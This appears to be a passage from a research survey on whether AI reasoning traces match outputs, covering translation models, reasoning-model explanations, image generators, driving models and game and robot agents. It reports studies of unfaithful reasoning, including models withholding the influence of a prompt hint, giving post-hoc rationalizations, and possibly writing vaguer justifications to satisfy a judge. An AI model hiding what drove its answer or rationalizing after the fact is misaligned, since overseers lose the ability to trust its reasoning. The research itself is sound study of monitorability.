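A sentence has many acceptable translations, but a translator can also get a word plainly wrong. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, sort the possibilities into four groups:

| | Good translation | Bad translation |
|---|---|---|
| No error found in the trace | Potentially aligned | Silent translation error |
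| Error found in the trace | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, wrong reason |

A translation can be consistent with its trace and still be in the worst of these groups. In one of Bao and Carpuat's examples, Qwen3-8B had to translate "a chick's down" into Spanish. In its trace, it chose *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón*, and it then used *plumilla* in the translation. A good translation with a flawed trace may be inconsistent, if the model dropped its mistaken choice when it wrote the translation. The mistake may also have been harmless, such as a misremembered grammar rule that didn't affect the sentence.

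Bao and Carpuat tested Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B on 100 English sentences for each of seven target languages. GPT-5.2 looked for sentences in the reasoning trace that misread the source, contradicted the rest of the trace or didn't match the translation. It judged each trace five times, and an error counted only if at least three judgments included it. Mistakes corrected later in the trace didn't count. 73% of Qwen's traces and 80% of Ministral's had at least one error. These figures combine all three kinds of error, so they don't measure how often the translation failed to match the trace.

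Bilingual annotators then checked 30 of Qwen's translations into Spanish and 30 into Urdu, with three annotators for each language.

| | Spanish | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Translations with no major error | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Flagged errors that annotators confirmed | 29 of 58 (50%) | 176 of 189 (93%) |
| Confirmed or borderline errors reflected in the translation | 84.0% | 41.1% |

In Spanish, half of the problems the judge flagged were not valid. Annotators noted that it had flagged reasonable word choices and applied grammar rules more strictly than a native speaker would. A high error rate from such a judge may partly reflect its excessive strictness, especially in languages that the model translates well.

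The last row is the closest figure here to a consistency rate, since it gives the share of mistaken decisions in the trace that also appeared in the translation. It isn't comparable with the 83% to 99% for code, because Niousha and colleagues counted all the claims in a dialogue, while Bao and Carpuat's figures cover only mistakes. Some of those mistakes may also have been flagged because the trace and the translation disagreed, which would itself lower the rate.

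Comparing Spanish with Urdu is fairer because the model and the questions were the same, but the Spanish figure rests on only about thirty errors. Bao and Carpuat suggest that the model partly corrected some of the Urdu mistakes later, or that those mistakes led to different ones in the translation, which made the connection hard to trace. A poor translation can therefore be inconsistent with the poor trace that preceded it.

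### What happened when the trace was corrected

Bao and Carpuat also edited the traces to see whether that would fix the translation errors. They put each edited trace into a new prompt, switched off the model's own thinking and asked for the translation again. The table gives the share of flagged errors this resolved in Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, from the lowest share to the highest.

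| Change to the trace | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning that the mistaken sentence needs checking | 0–6% | 41–60% |
| Delete the mistaken sentence | 3–7% | 47–61% |
| Keep the trace and add a note explaining the error | 21–32% | 64–82% |
| Delete the sentence and have the model redo the reasoning after it | 50–62% | 52–70% |
| Replace the trace with one written with a correct translation in view | 72–84% | 84–89% |

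Deleting a mistaken sentence from Qwen's reasoning almost never removed the mistake from its translation. Bao and Carpuat take this as a sign of limited faithfulness, but Qwen may have learned the wrong Spanish word for a chick's down, in which case it would probably use that word with or without the sentence. The trace would then accurately record the model's mistaken belief, even though the translation didn't depend on the written sentence.

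Ministral looks much more responsive, but some of that may come from the procedure. The new translation was generated with a different prompt and with thinking off, so it could differ from the original even if nobody had edited the trace. Bao and Carpuat don't report a resolution rate for unedited traces, which would show how many errors disappear from the change in procedure alone.

Resolving the flagged error often did little to improve the translation as a whole. Bao and Carpuat measured quality with COMET, an automatic score that usually falls between 0 and 1. When Ministral redid its reasoning, its score fell by 0.07 to 0.20 across the seven languages, so the new reasoning evidently introduced new problems. Even the traces written with access to a correct translation changed the score by less than 0.03 in the five languages above.

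The results for Urdu and Cantonese are odd. Qwen resolved at most 2.2% of errors in either language, however the trace was changed. When the traces were based on a correct translation, its COMET score for Urdu rose by 0.107, the largest gain in the experiment, yet only 1 of 399 errors counted as resolved. The check for resolved errors may not have worked properly in these languages. That seems at least as likely as a translation improving so much while keeping nearly all its flagged errors.

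### Shortened reasoning and the explanation given to the user

Many reasoning models explain their answer to the user after they finish the trace, so a response can contain two accounts of the same decision. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared these accounts in eight small open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Most of the tasks were maths problems, but they also included harmful requests and questions about opinions.

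The paper used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to check for three faults. In self-disagreement, the trace reaches one answer and the output gives another. In what the paper calls post-hoc rationalization, the answers agree but the explanation doesn't match the reasoning. For example, the model may guess in its trace and then give the user a confident derivation. In withholding, the model changes its answer because of something in the prompt, such as a hint, but doesn't mention it in the trace or the output.

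Self-disagreement exceeded 30% in the two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B. Yang and colleagues calculated this rate only for cases in which the model changed its answer after they altered the prompt, so it is not the rate for ordinary responses. If the model changed its answer in 40% of cases, for example, a 30% rate would amount to 12% of all responses, plus an unknown number from the excluded cases.

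Yang and colleagues describe all three faults as "scheming" behaviours. That seems too strong, at least for self-disagreement. The smallest models disagreed with themselves most often, as one would expect if they were just making mistakes.

Yang and colleagues mainly asked whether a model's output follows its reasoning less often when the reasoning is shorter. Developers want shorter traces because long ones are slow and expensive. To shorten them, the researchers tried filling in the trace in advance with a statement that the thinking was finished and, separately, asking the model to stay within a token budget set at the average length of its normal responses to that task.

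The budget cut the trace's share of the response from 78% to 33% for Qwen3-8B and from 83% to 37% for Qwen3-4B, and withholding increased. Yang and colleagues worry that models pressed to be brief will omit the parts of their reasoning that a human supervisor most needs to see. But a shorter trace has less room for any detail, including a hint, so withholding would probably increase somewhat even if the model were no more likely to omit hints than other details.

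The token budget was also a hard limit, which distorted some measurements. In one published example, a model ran out of tokens on a maths problem before it reached an answer. With a hint in the prompt, it answered B straight away and then gave its working. The judge counted this as a changed answer because only one of the responses had an answer. Cases like this make a model look inconsistent when it only ran out of tokens, and they can enter the group in which Yang and colleagues looked for the three faults.

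Another of their examples is closer to a generative task. They asked DeepSeek-R1-14B for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, and it refused both with and without a token budget. Without one, it planned to explain the risks and suggest legal alternatives, and its reply did both. With a budget of 375 tokens, it still planned to explain why it couldn't help, but it replied with a one-sentence refusal that gave no reason. The whole response used 291 tokens, which left room for the explanation. Whether this counts as a mismatch depends on the judge's rules, as with the refusal about drilling in Santano's tests.

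## Do image generators draw what their plans describe?

In text and code tasks, the same model writes both the reasoning trace and the output. An image generator has to turn a written plan into pixels, and a separate component often does the drawing. A sound plan can therefore have little effect on the picture, either because part of the plan never reaches that component or because the component can't draw what the plan describes.

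### How a plan reaches the picture

Many image generators work by diffusion. They start with random noise and refine it into a picture over dozens of steps, guided at each step by numbers that represent the text. The noise comes from a random seed, so the same text and seed normally give the same picture. Researchers can keep the seed fixed, change the plan and see how the picture changes.

In older systems such as the open model SDXL, a text encoder turns the prompt into these numbers. SDXL's encoder uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and reads only 77 tokens. A language model's plan has to go into the prompt, so SDXL never receives any part of it beyond that limit. Even text that fits may have little effect, since *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP gained little from a long caption after about the first twenty tokens.

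Unified models, which handle both text and pictures, can avoid this bottleneck. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAGEL, which has one part for text and another for drawing. Both parts work on the same sequence of tokens, so the drawing part has access to every word of the prompt and the trace. Other systems first compress the language model's context into a small number of vectors, which Deng and colleagues considered risky for long reasoning.

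Generators can also fail to use information they receive. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) found that many generators use little more from the encoder than the meaning and order of the words, and work out the sentence structure themselves. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave generators a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the start of the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens in the signal from Qwen-Image-2.1's text encoder, yet the generator wrote none of the answers. Emu3.5 doesn't pass the answer in its written reasoning to the part that draws. The correct answer appeared in 34.3% of its text responses but only 0.5% of its pictures.

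### Replacing the plan with something else

Written reasoning improves pictures on some tests. Deng and colleagues reported that BAGEL's score on WISE rose from 0.52 to 0.70 when it wrote a reasoning trace first. WISE is a set of prompts that describe something without naming it, so the model has to work out what to draw. But comparing scores with and without a trace can't show whether the improvement came from the plan's details, from the name of the thing to draw or just from the extra words.

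Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, separated these possibilities by replacing the trace. They used 215 WISE prompts and kept the generator, its settings and the seeds fixed. In place of BAGEL's own trace, which averaged 131 words, they inserted one of several texts:

- filler of about the same length, made of general remarks about lighting and composition
- an eight-word name for the subject from Qwen3-8B, a language model with no connection to BAGEL
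- a sentence of about 30 words from Qwen3-8B that identified the subject and gave a few visual details
- the benchmark's own 37-word reference description

A model judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, compared each picture with the reference description, without access to the trace, and scored it 0, 1 or 2. BAGEL averaged 0.87 without any trace. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on T2I-R1, a generator whose reasoning had been trained with reinforcement learning, and on SDXL with Qwen3-8B as its planner. The table shows the gain over the no-trace score.

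| Text in place of the trace | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | SDXL with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| The system's own plan | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| Name from Qwen3-8B | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Sentence from Qwen3-8B | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |
| Reference description | +0.64 | +0.76 | +0.41 |

Extra words alone didn't help any of the three. One sentence from an outside model was worth about as much to BAGEL as its own much longer reasoning. (In the last column, the sentence isn't from an outside model, because Qwen3-8B also wrote the full plans.)

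The benefit depended heavily on naming the subject correctly. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues asked BAGEL to name the subject of each prompt, and it was right for 53% of the 175 prompts they checked. A trace with only that name raised the score by 0.33 when the name was right and by 0.05 when it was wrong. If BAGEL already drew the subject correctly without a trace, neither its own reasoning nor the reference description improved the score.

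Xu and colleagues conclude that the generator uses a trace as a specification of what to draw rather than carrying it out as a plan. The two uses seem less different than the conclusion suggests, because if the trace identifies the subject as a raccoon and BAGEL then draws a raccoon, it has carried out the most important part of the plan. BAGEL's own sentence can still be relevant even though another model's sentence works equally well.

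The WISE score also doesn't measure consistency, because the judge compares the picture with the correct subject, not with the trace. For one prompt about a bird that embodies French heritage, BAGEL's reasoning ended with a spaniel in a palace. A picture of that spaniel would match the trace but should still get a 0.

### A gain that only the judge saw

The judge scored pictures generated from the reference description 0.24 points higher than those generated from BAGEL's own reasoning. To check this, Xu and colleagues had two people who did not know which text had produced each picture label pictures for 40 other prompts.

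| Gain over no trace, same 40 prompts | Human annotators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| BAGEL's own reasoning | +0.56 | +0.33 |
| Reference description | +0.59 | +0.70 |

The annotators confirmed that BAGEL's reasoning helped and found no clear effect from filler. But their scores for BAGEL's reasoning and the reference description differed by only 0.03 points, while the judge's scores differed by 0.38.

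Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that the two are equally good. Even that is uncertain with 40 prompts. The standard error of the human-rated difference is 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.25. The interval excludes the judge's 0.38 on these prompts but includes its 0.24 on the larger set.

The judge had seemed reliable in an earlier check on 168 pictures, where it agreed more closely with the majority of four annotators than any two of them agreed with each other. But that check had too few pictures of each kind to reveal a bias towards one kind of trace.

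The first judge scored the sentence from Qwen3-8B 0.13 points higher than T2I-R1's own plan, but a second judge scored them equally. Xu and colleagues say the second judge comes from a different family, but both belong to the Qwen-VL series and may share some weaknesses.

### Changing one detail at a time

The WISE results mainly concern the subject of the picture. To see what happens to the rest of a plan, Xu and colleagues wrote 20 scenes, each with a vague prompt and a detailed plan. One prompt was only for a photo of a kitchen windowsill. Its plan specified a green watering can, exactly two small potted plants, a glass jar to the left of the can and no cat.

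They then edited one detail at a time, changing green to pink, two plants to five, left to right, and "no cat" to a clearly visible cat. They generated three pictures per scene from each version of the plan, or 60 per version, and a model judge answered a fixed question about each detail. The next table shows how much more often the new detail appeared after the edit than before it, in percentage points.

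| Edited detail | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 67 | 75 | 53 |
| Number of objects | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Left or right | 20 | 43 | −2 |
| Absent object made present | 37 | 57 | 27 |

Colour edits usually showed up in the picture, but changes to the number of objects rarely did. Spatial edits had no effect on SDXL, some effect on BAGEL and a considerable effect on T2I-R1.

Editing the position in T2I-R1's plan changed many pictures, but stating the original position made the correct arrangement only 7 points more common than leaving it out. Xu and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the plan's wording but not its meaning. Another result gives this some support: a paraphrase with the same meaning made T2I-R1 get the colour right 37 points less often. However, the spatial result could also come from a tendency to put the jar on the left. In that case, stating "left"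 would improve few pictures, while changing it to "right" could alter many.

BAGEL's results also show why a consistency rate needs a baseline. The first two columns below give the share of its pictures that contained each of four details when the plan omitted all four and when it stated them.

| Detail | Not stated | In the plan | In the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 22% | 80% | 95% |
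| Number of objects | 18% | 35% | 43% |
| Left or right | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Object absent | 83% | 70% | 73% |

On average, 60.5% of the details in the plan matched the picture. But 44.5% would have matched even if the plan had never mentioned them, so the plan added only 16 percentage points, mostly from colour.

In the absence row, BAGEL left the object out less often when the plan said it was absent (70%) than when the plan didn't mention it, though this drop could be chance (p = 0.09). A consistency check would miss the drop because 70% looks respectable on its own. SDXL showed a similar drop of 12 points, and T2I-R1 showed none.

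Other research supports the idea that image generators have trouble with negation. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generator setups on 4,800 prompts, with phrases such as "a non-red cup". Nine did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. Of all the statements that failed, 41.5% were negated ones where the picture showed what the prompt ruled out. The study compared negation with positive instructions, so these figures don't show whether ruling something out works worse than not mentioning it.

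### Is the generator ignoring the plan?

A wrong number of plants could mean that BAGEL ignores its plan, or that it can't draw exactly two plants wherever the instruction appears. To find out which, Xu and colleagues moved the same four sentences from the plan to the user's prompt. The last column of the table above gives the results.

Much of BAGEL's failure to follow its plans comes from its limited ability to draw the details they describe. When the prompt asked for those details directly, only colour appeared reliably. BAGEL drew the right number of objects in only 43% of pictures, and it included a forbidden object in more than a quarter.

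The prompt had an advantage of 3 to 15 points. The evidence is least clear for left and right, where the instruction added 15 points in the prompt but only 2 in the plan. With 20 scenes, neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, so image generators may still neglect spatial plans to some extent.

Xu and colleagues also tested BAGEL on GenEval, a benchmark whose prompts state the composition outright, such as "a photo of two dogs". Reasoning raised accuracy only from 88.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy on position rose from 84.8% to 91.4%, but accuracy on counting, which had by far the most room for improvement, rose only from 44.7% to 47.4%. Planning the number of objects doesn't help much if the generator can't draw that many.

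### Plans that get cut off

A simpler problem with SDXL is that 93% of Qwen3-8B's plans exceeded its text encoder's limit. The plans had a median length of 117 CLIP tokens. When Xu and colleagues cut them to 75 tokens and generated the images again, 272 of 286 were byte-for-byte identical to the originals.

They also moved the four details to the end of the plan, behind 71 words of general remarks. The share of SDXL pictures with the right colour fell from 67% to 20%, about the same as when the plan didn't mention colour. BAGEL, which has no such cutoff, did no worse on colour after the move. Comparing an SDXL picture with its full plan would reveal missing details, but SDXL never received the sentences describing them.

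When the researchers told the planner its length limit, it wrote 47 tokens and the WISE gain rose from 0.18 to 0.28. A single sentence identifying the subject did about as well (0.30), which Xu and colleagues interpret as evidence that a full plan adds nothing further. That conclusion goes too far, because the WISE judge checks only whether the picture shows the described subject. A better arrangement of the scene would earn few points, even if SDXL followed it exactly.

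BAGEL's own plans also contain less detail to follow. When the researchers didn't supply a detailed plan, its traces for the 20 scenes never stated a left-right relation. Two contained a number, and three mentioned that something should be absent. The traces mostly described style. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the trace even lost a checkable detail from the request. The user wanted a cat twice as large as the dog next to it, but BAGEL's trace called the cat "significantly larger" and added vibrant colours and soft light. A picture could easily match this plan and still get the relative sizes wrong.

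### Why less reasoning can give a better picture

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open unified models on a benchmark of 2,000 tasks with definite results, divided equally among code, arithmetic, spatial arrangements, object attributes and short texts. In one task, a street vendor is about to put sour cream on a taco when the customer shouts "No dairy!" The model has to work out that the finished taco has no sour cream and then draw the taco.

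Yang and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the model drew from the user's prompt. In the second, it wrote a reasoning trace that ended with a refined prompt describing the intended picture, then drew with the user's prompt and the whole trace in its context. In the third, it drew from the refined prompt alone. The table gives the share of correct pictures on a subset of 500 tasks.

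| What the generator received | BAGEL | Range for all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 6.6% | 4.2–8.2% |
| Prompt, reasoning and refined prompt | 17.8% | 5.2–23.4% |
| Refined prompt only | 62.6% | 14.4–62.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but discarding it afterwards helped more. A second model judge found that 93.4% of BAGEL's traces reached the right result. Since only 17.8% of its pictures were correct in the second condition, BAGEL must have reasoned correctly but drawn the wrong picture on at least 75.6% of the tasks. This assumes that both judges were right, but they agreed with human labels over 90% of the time, so the gap is too large to be mainly judge error.

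Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to interference from the surrounding text. BAGEL's trace correctly ruled out the sour cream, but the taco in its picture had some. The word "cream" may still influence the drawing even after the reasoning has rejected the ingredient. The model's attention weights fit this explanation, since a token of the earlier reasoning received, on average, more than half as much weight as a token of the refined prompt.

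A more direct test kept the refined prompt fixed and changed the text before it. BAGEL got 62.6% of pictures right with the refined prompt alone, 21.0% with its original reasoning in front and 16.4% with reasoning from an unrelated task. Length can't explain the drop, because accuracy fell only to 56.6% when the researchers repeated the refined prompt eight times. Xu and colleagues' filler, which named no objects, colours or numbers, also did little damage to BAGEL. Reasoning from an unrelated task is full of such details, so the two results suggest that stray content causes most of the harm.

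When Yang and colleagues gave BAGEL refined prompts that people had checked against the correct result, it still failed on 30.4% of tasks, so interference explains only some of its failures. The remaining failures reflect its drawing ability more than its use of reasoning. The rates also depend on task difficulty, which the researchers reduced by limiting the number of objects and the length of texts because current models did poorly with more objects and longer texts.

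### Generators that follow their plans closely

GoT-R1, a small open model, usually does draw what it plans. It writes the coordinates of a box for each object before it draws. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, found that 94% of GoT-R1's pictures had the spatial relation given in the plan. Swapping the two boxes in each plan without changing the user's prompt reduced the share of pictures that matched the prompt from 75% to 48%. Swapping the colours in the plan also recoloured many of the objects.

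GoT-R1's mistakes were mostly in its plans. About one plan in five got the requested relation wrong, and when the plan was wrong, the picture usually was too. The wording of the request had a large effect. The model planned correctly for about 98% of requests with "on the left of" but only 54% when the same layouts were described with "on the right of".

Gonuguntla's results also depended on the judge. An older visual question-answering model scored the pictures higher after she swapped the boxes, although the layouts had clearly become worse. She therefore relied on an object detector, which agreed with the human majority 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the older model. A more recent judge from the Qwen-VL series reached 84%, so Xu and colleagues' weak spatial results are probably not due to a judge that can't assess layout. They had expected models with coordinates to behave differently,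 since a box is a more direct instruction than a phrase like "to the left of".

Some newer generators also follow a plan well when it consists of a short answer. In Chu and colleagues' test with the question cards, SenseNova wrote the correct answer in 287 of the 290 pictures where its trace contained it, and in only 1 of the other 10. InternVL-U did so in only 36 of 148 pictures where its trace contained the answer. In every tested image or video generator that relies on a separate program to rewrite the prompt, deleting the answer from the rewritten prompt reduced accuracy to almost zero.

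The experiments on detailed plans cover a narrow range of scenes and models. Xu and colleagues' field test has only 20 scenes and four kinds of detail. SDXL is an old design, and BAGEL and T2I-R1 are small by current standards. The best commercial generators answered 92% to 98% of Chu and colleagues' cards correctly, but they always reason or rewrite the prompt first. Yang and colleagues left such systems out of their comparison because the companies hide the intermediate reasoning, so outside researchers can't replace it or check the picture against it.

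## Do driving models and game agents act as their reasoning says?

Driving models, robots and game agents turn a written plan into movement, and a mismatch between the two can lead to a collision. Many of them are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, write some reasoning and then issue an action. For a driving model, the action is usually a trajectory, a list of waypoints that give the car's position at short intervals over the next few seconds.

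### Turning a trajectory into a manoeuvre

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies both a model's reasoning trace and its trajectory as accelerate, maintain speed or decelerate. Three language models vote on the trace's category, and a rule classifies the trajectory by comparing the car's current speed with the model's next target speed. Ambiguous cases can belong to two categories, and the trace agrees with the trajectory if they share at least one. Below 5 metres per second, "maintain speed" counts as accelerating, because the car still has to reach its cruising speed.

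Steering is harder to categorize because it depends on the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, planned to nudge left around a trash bin. Its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the line the car was pointing along. But the road also bent right, and within its lane the car moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it, so the model had done what it planned. When the researchers gave their model judges the car's position in the lane as well as the raw waypoints, all four judges improved. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, went from wrongly flagging 15 of 74 consistent trajectories to wrongly flagging 4.

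Those figures come from comparing the judges with human labels on 150 traces and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. The annotators first set aside 50 traces that misdescribed the scene, proposed something dangerous or didn't make sense. In 26 of the remaining 100, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, although most of the mismatched trajectories were safe.

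In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found much lower agreement for the same model, Alpamayo 1.5. They checked only whether the car ended up on the side that its reasoning named. The two matched in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5, no better than a coin toss, and in 187 of 202 (93%) for AutoVLA, another open model tested on a different dataset.

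The Alpamayo figure is probably too low. Manalu and colleagues judged whether the car moved left or right by the trajectory's final sideways position, apparently without allowing for bends in the road, so they would have counted the nudge around the trash bin as a move to the right. Small nudges are the easiest to misread. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories typically ended about 7 metres apart, so few bends would hide the difference.

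### Five checks on one decision

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, also checked the steps between the camera image and the movement. Their driving model first writes a trace in a fixed format. In the trace, the model describes the scene, justifies its next move in two or three sentences, and chooses a "meta-action", a pair of labels for speed and steering such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds.

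Each of the five checks compares two parts of this sequence. The failures below are invented examples in which a fallen tree blocks the car's lane.

| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Camera image and scene description | The description is of a clear road |
| E2 | Scene description and justification | The justification relies on an oncoming car that isn't in the description |
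| E3 | Justification and meta-action | The justification is for changing lanes, but the label is "lane keeping" |
| E4 | Meta-action and waypoints | The label is "stop", but the car keeps its speed |
| E5 | Justification and waypoints | The justification is for braking before the tree, but the car speeds up |

Only E4 and E5 compare the trace with the output. E5 can catch mismatches that E3 and E4 miss. For example, a plan to brake and then steer around the tree and a trajectory that changes lanes without braking both fit the steering label "lane change left".

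Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each trace using the camera image, an overhead plot of the trajectory and a chart of the car's speed. A trace passes overall only if it passes all five checks. Four people labelled 100 traces for comparison. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of the traces, depending on the check.

Gemini's instructions differ from the definition of E2. They tell Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description, so a justification could contradict the model's own description and still pass. Under the instructions for E5, a justification also passes if it is too vague to make a specific claim about movement, whereas Anwar and colleagues' method counts vague traces against the model.

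### Accurate trajectories with inconsistent explanations

Foutter and colleagues took a model that had learned from examples of driving with written reasoning and used reinforcement learning to train five versions of it with different rewards. The table gives the results for about 20,000 scenarios in Germany, while the training data came from the United States. Trajectory error is the average distance from the path the human driver took, and the other columns show the percentage of traces that passed.

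| What the training rewarded | Trajectory error (m) | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Trajectory close to the driver's | 4.17 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Trajectory more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning for another manoeuvre | 4.20 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
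| Output that a model judge finds similar to a reference | 4.28 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
| Pinocchio: trajectory close to the driver's, and agreement on the five checks | 4.32 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 61.4 |
| Reasoning that makes the model's own trajectory more probable | 5.55 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 | 25.0 |

About 41% of the justifications from the two most accurate models didn't match their movement (E5), among the highest failure rates. Foutter and colleagues see a tension between accuracy and faithfulness, but it appears only among the four most accurate models, whose trajectory errors differ by less than 4%. The two least accurate models were even less consistent, and training for accuracy alone raised the share of traces that passed every check from 27.7% to 43.4%.

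In every version, at least 95% of justifications matched the verbal meta-action, but only 38% to 71% matched the waypoints for movement.

Failures also tended to occur together. Based on the percentages for the model trained only on trajectories, at least 84% of traces with an accurate scene description passed all the other checks. When the description was wrong, at most a third passed E5. One explanation is that when a model misreads the scene, its driving also stops following its reasoning. Another is that Gemini gives all five verdicts in one reply, so finding one mistake may make it more likely to fail the trace on the other checks.

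Pinocchio is a small model that estimates the probability of passing each check. It learned from 40,000 examples that Gemini had labelled, including some with deliberate errors, such as a justification from a different scene. The driving model's reward includes the sum of the logarithms of the five probabilities:

r = Σₑ log Pₑ(consistent)

With this formula, one clear failure outweighs several passes. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5, but if one of them falls to 0.01, it is about −5.

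Training with Pinocchio improved results on every check compared with training on trajectories alone, including a gain of 12 percentage points on E5, but raised the trajectory error by about 4%. It did better on E4 and E5 than training with the reference judge, but worse on E1 and E2, the two checks that Pinocchio predicts least accurately.

Some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini accepts, since Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's examples and graded the final results. The driving model could also have improved on E5 by writing vaguer justifications.

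Foutter and colleagues then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 camera images. They report that the Pinocchio-trained model responded consistently, in both reasoning and movement, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5 (7.6% versus 4.6%). Those rates amount to about five scenes and three scenes, too few to show that the models differ.

### Does faithful reasoning have to be consistent?

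Foutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is agreement between the trace and the action that a judge can assess by observing both, so it is a form of consistency. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the trace determine the action, and testing it requires an intervention. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right" in a mechanistically faithful model's trace, the car must turn right, and the model must be unable to recover the original path directly from the camera image.

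They argue that the first kind is necessary for the second. In their account, a faithful model works as a chain from image to scene description, justification, meta-action and waypoints. Each step depends only on the one before it and should therefore agree with it, as the waypoints should with the meta-action. A perfect judge would then pass every trace from such a model. But passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful, because post-hoc reasoning can pass these checks, as it can any other consistency check.

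The claim about sufficiency seems right, but the claim about necessity needs an extra assumption. A model that always turned left after writing "turn right" would depend completely on its trace and fail E4 every time. The proof works only if each step also carries out the previous one correctly. The chain is also too strict, because the words "turn right" don't contain enough information to steer around a particular corner. The waypoints of any usable driving model must also depend on the camera images.

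In Nguyen and colleagues' simulated driving scenarios, the speed changes of a model called ORION agreed with its reasoning 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and distance. Alpamayo 1.5 was often less consistent, with agreement as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car.

Replacing the reasoning reversed the order of the two models. ORION braked when given one of its own traces, but it braked by almost the same amount when the words were shuffled, and nearly twice as much when the text was just the word "depicts" repeated. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text describing a non-existent car made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. In simulation, text describing a clear road made it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped when it used its own reasoning.

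Manalu and colleagues found a similar reversal. On the dataset where they tested both models, AutoVLA went to the side it had stated 89% of the time, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so 46% of the time. But changing the stated decision moved AutoVLA's trajectory 1% to 10% as much as blanking its cameras did, compared with 14% to 19% for Alpamayo 1.5.

These results don't strictly refute the necessity claim, because none of the models comes close to the ideal chain. Timing also lowered Alpamayo's consistency in the simulator, because its reasoning often still called for braking when the car had almost stopped. The model had been trained on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar simulated images made it rely more on the text. Even so, reasoning mattered less in the model with the higher consistency rate.

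### Failed intentions and accidental successes

In most of the mismatches so far, the model failed to do what its reasoning said. An agent can also succeed for a reason it never stated. In *EscapeCraft*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) put models in simulated escape rooms and noticed one that aimed at a TV but obtained a key instead.

To measure this, they compared the rationale that a model wrote for a successful grab with the simulator's report of what happened. GPT-4o judged whether the success followed from the reasoning (1) or was accidental (0). These are the results for rooms where the model needed both a password and a key:

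| Model | Grabs that succeeded | Intent-outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.36% | 26.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.43% | 26.64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.21% | 21.74% |

Wang and colleagues compare the two columns directly, but the columns seem to have different denominators. If both were shares of all grabs, Gemini would have had more intended successes than total successes. The second column is therefore most likely a share of successful grabs. In that case, nearly three-quarters of GPT-4o's successes would have been accidental, and only about 8% of all its grabs would have worked as intended. But GPT-4o judged its own reasoning, and a vague aim such as searching the table could make a sensible grab look accidental. All three models are also old.

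An agent that plans correctly but acts wrongly needs a different remedy from one that plans wrongly and succeeds by luck. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied a robot arm that planned to pick up soup but grasped the cream cheese. Its plans were correct on all the familiar tasks in one test, so most of its failures came from the movement. They had the model propose several action sequences, simulated each one and executed the one whose outcome best matched the plan. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%, but it wouldn't help an agent whose plan was wrong.

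*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) makes the same distinction for agents that operate phones, by scoring the reasoning and the action separately against the correct step. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong action was the more common mismatch, even in strong models. The cause may simply be a misplaced click. In an example from *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the agent's plan is to open the Tasks app, but it gives the coordinates of the camera app.

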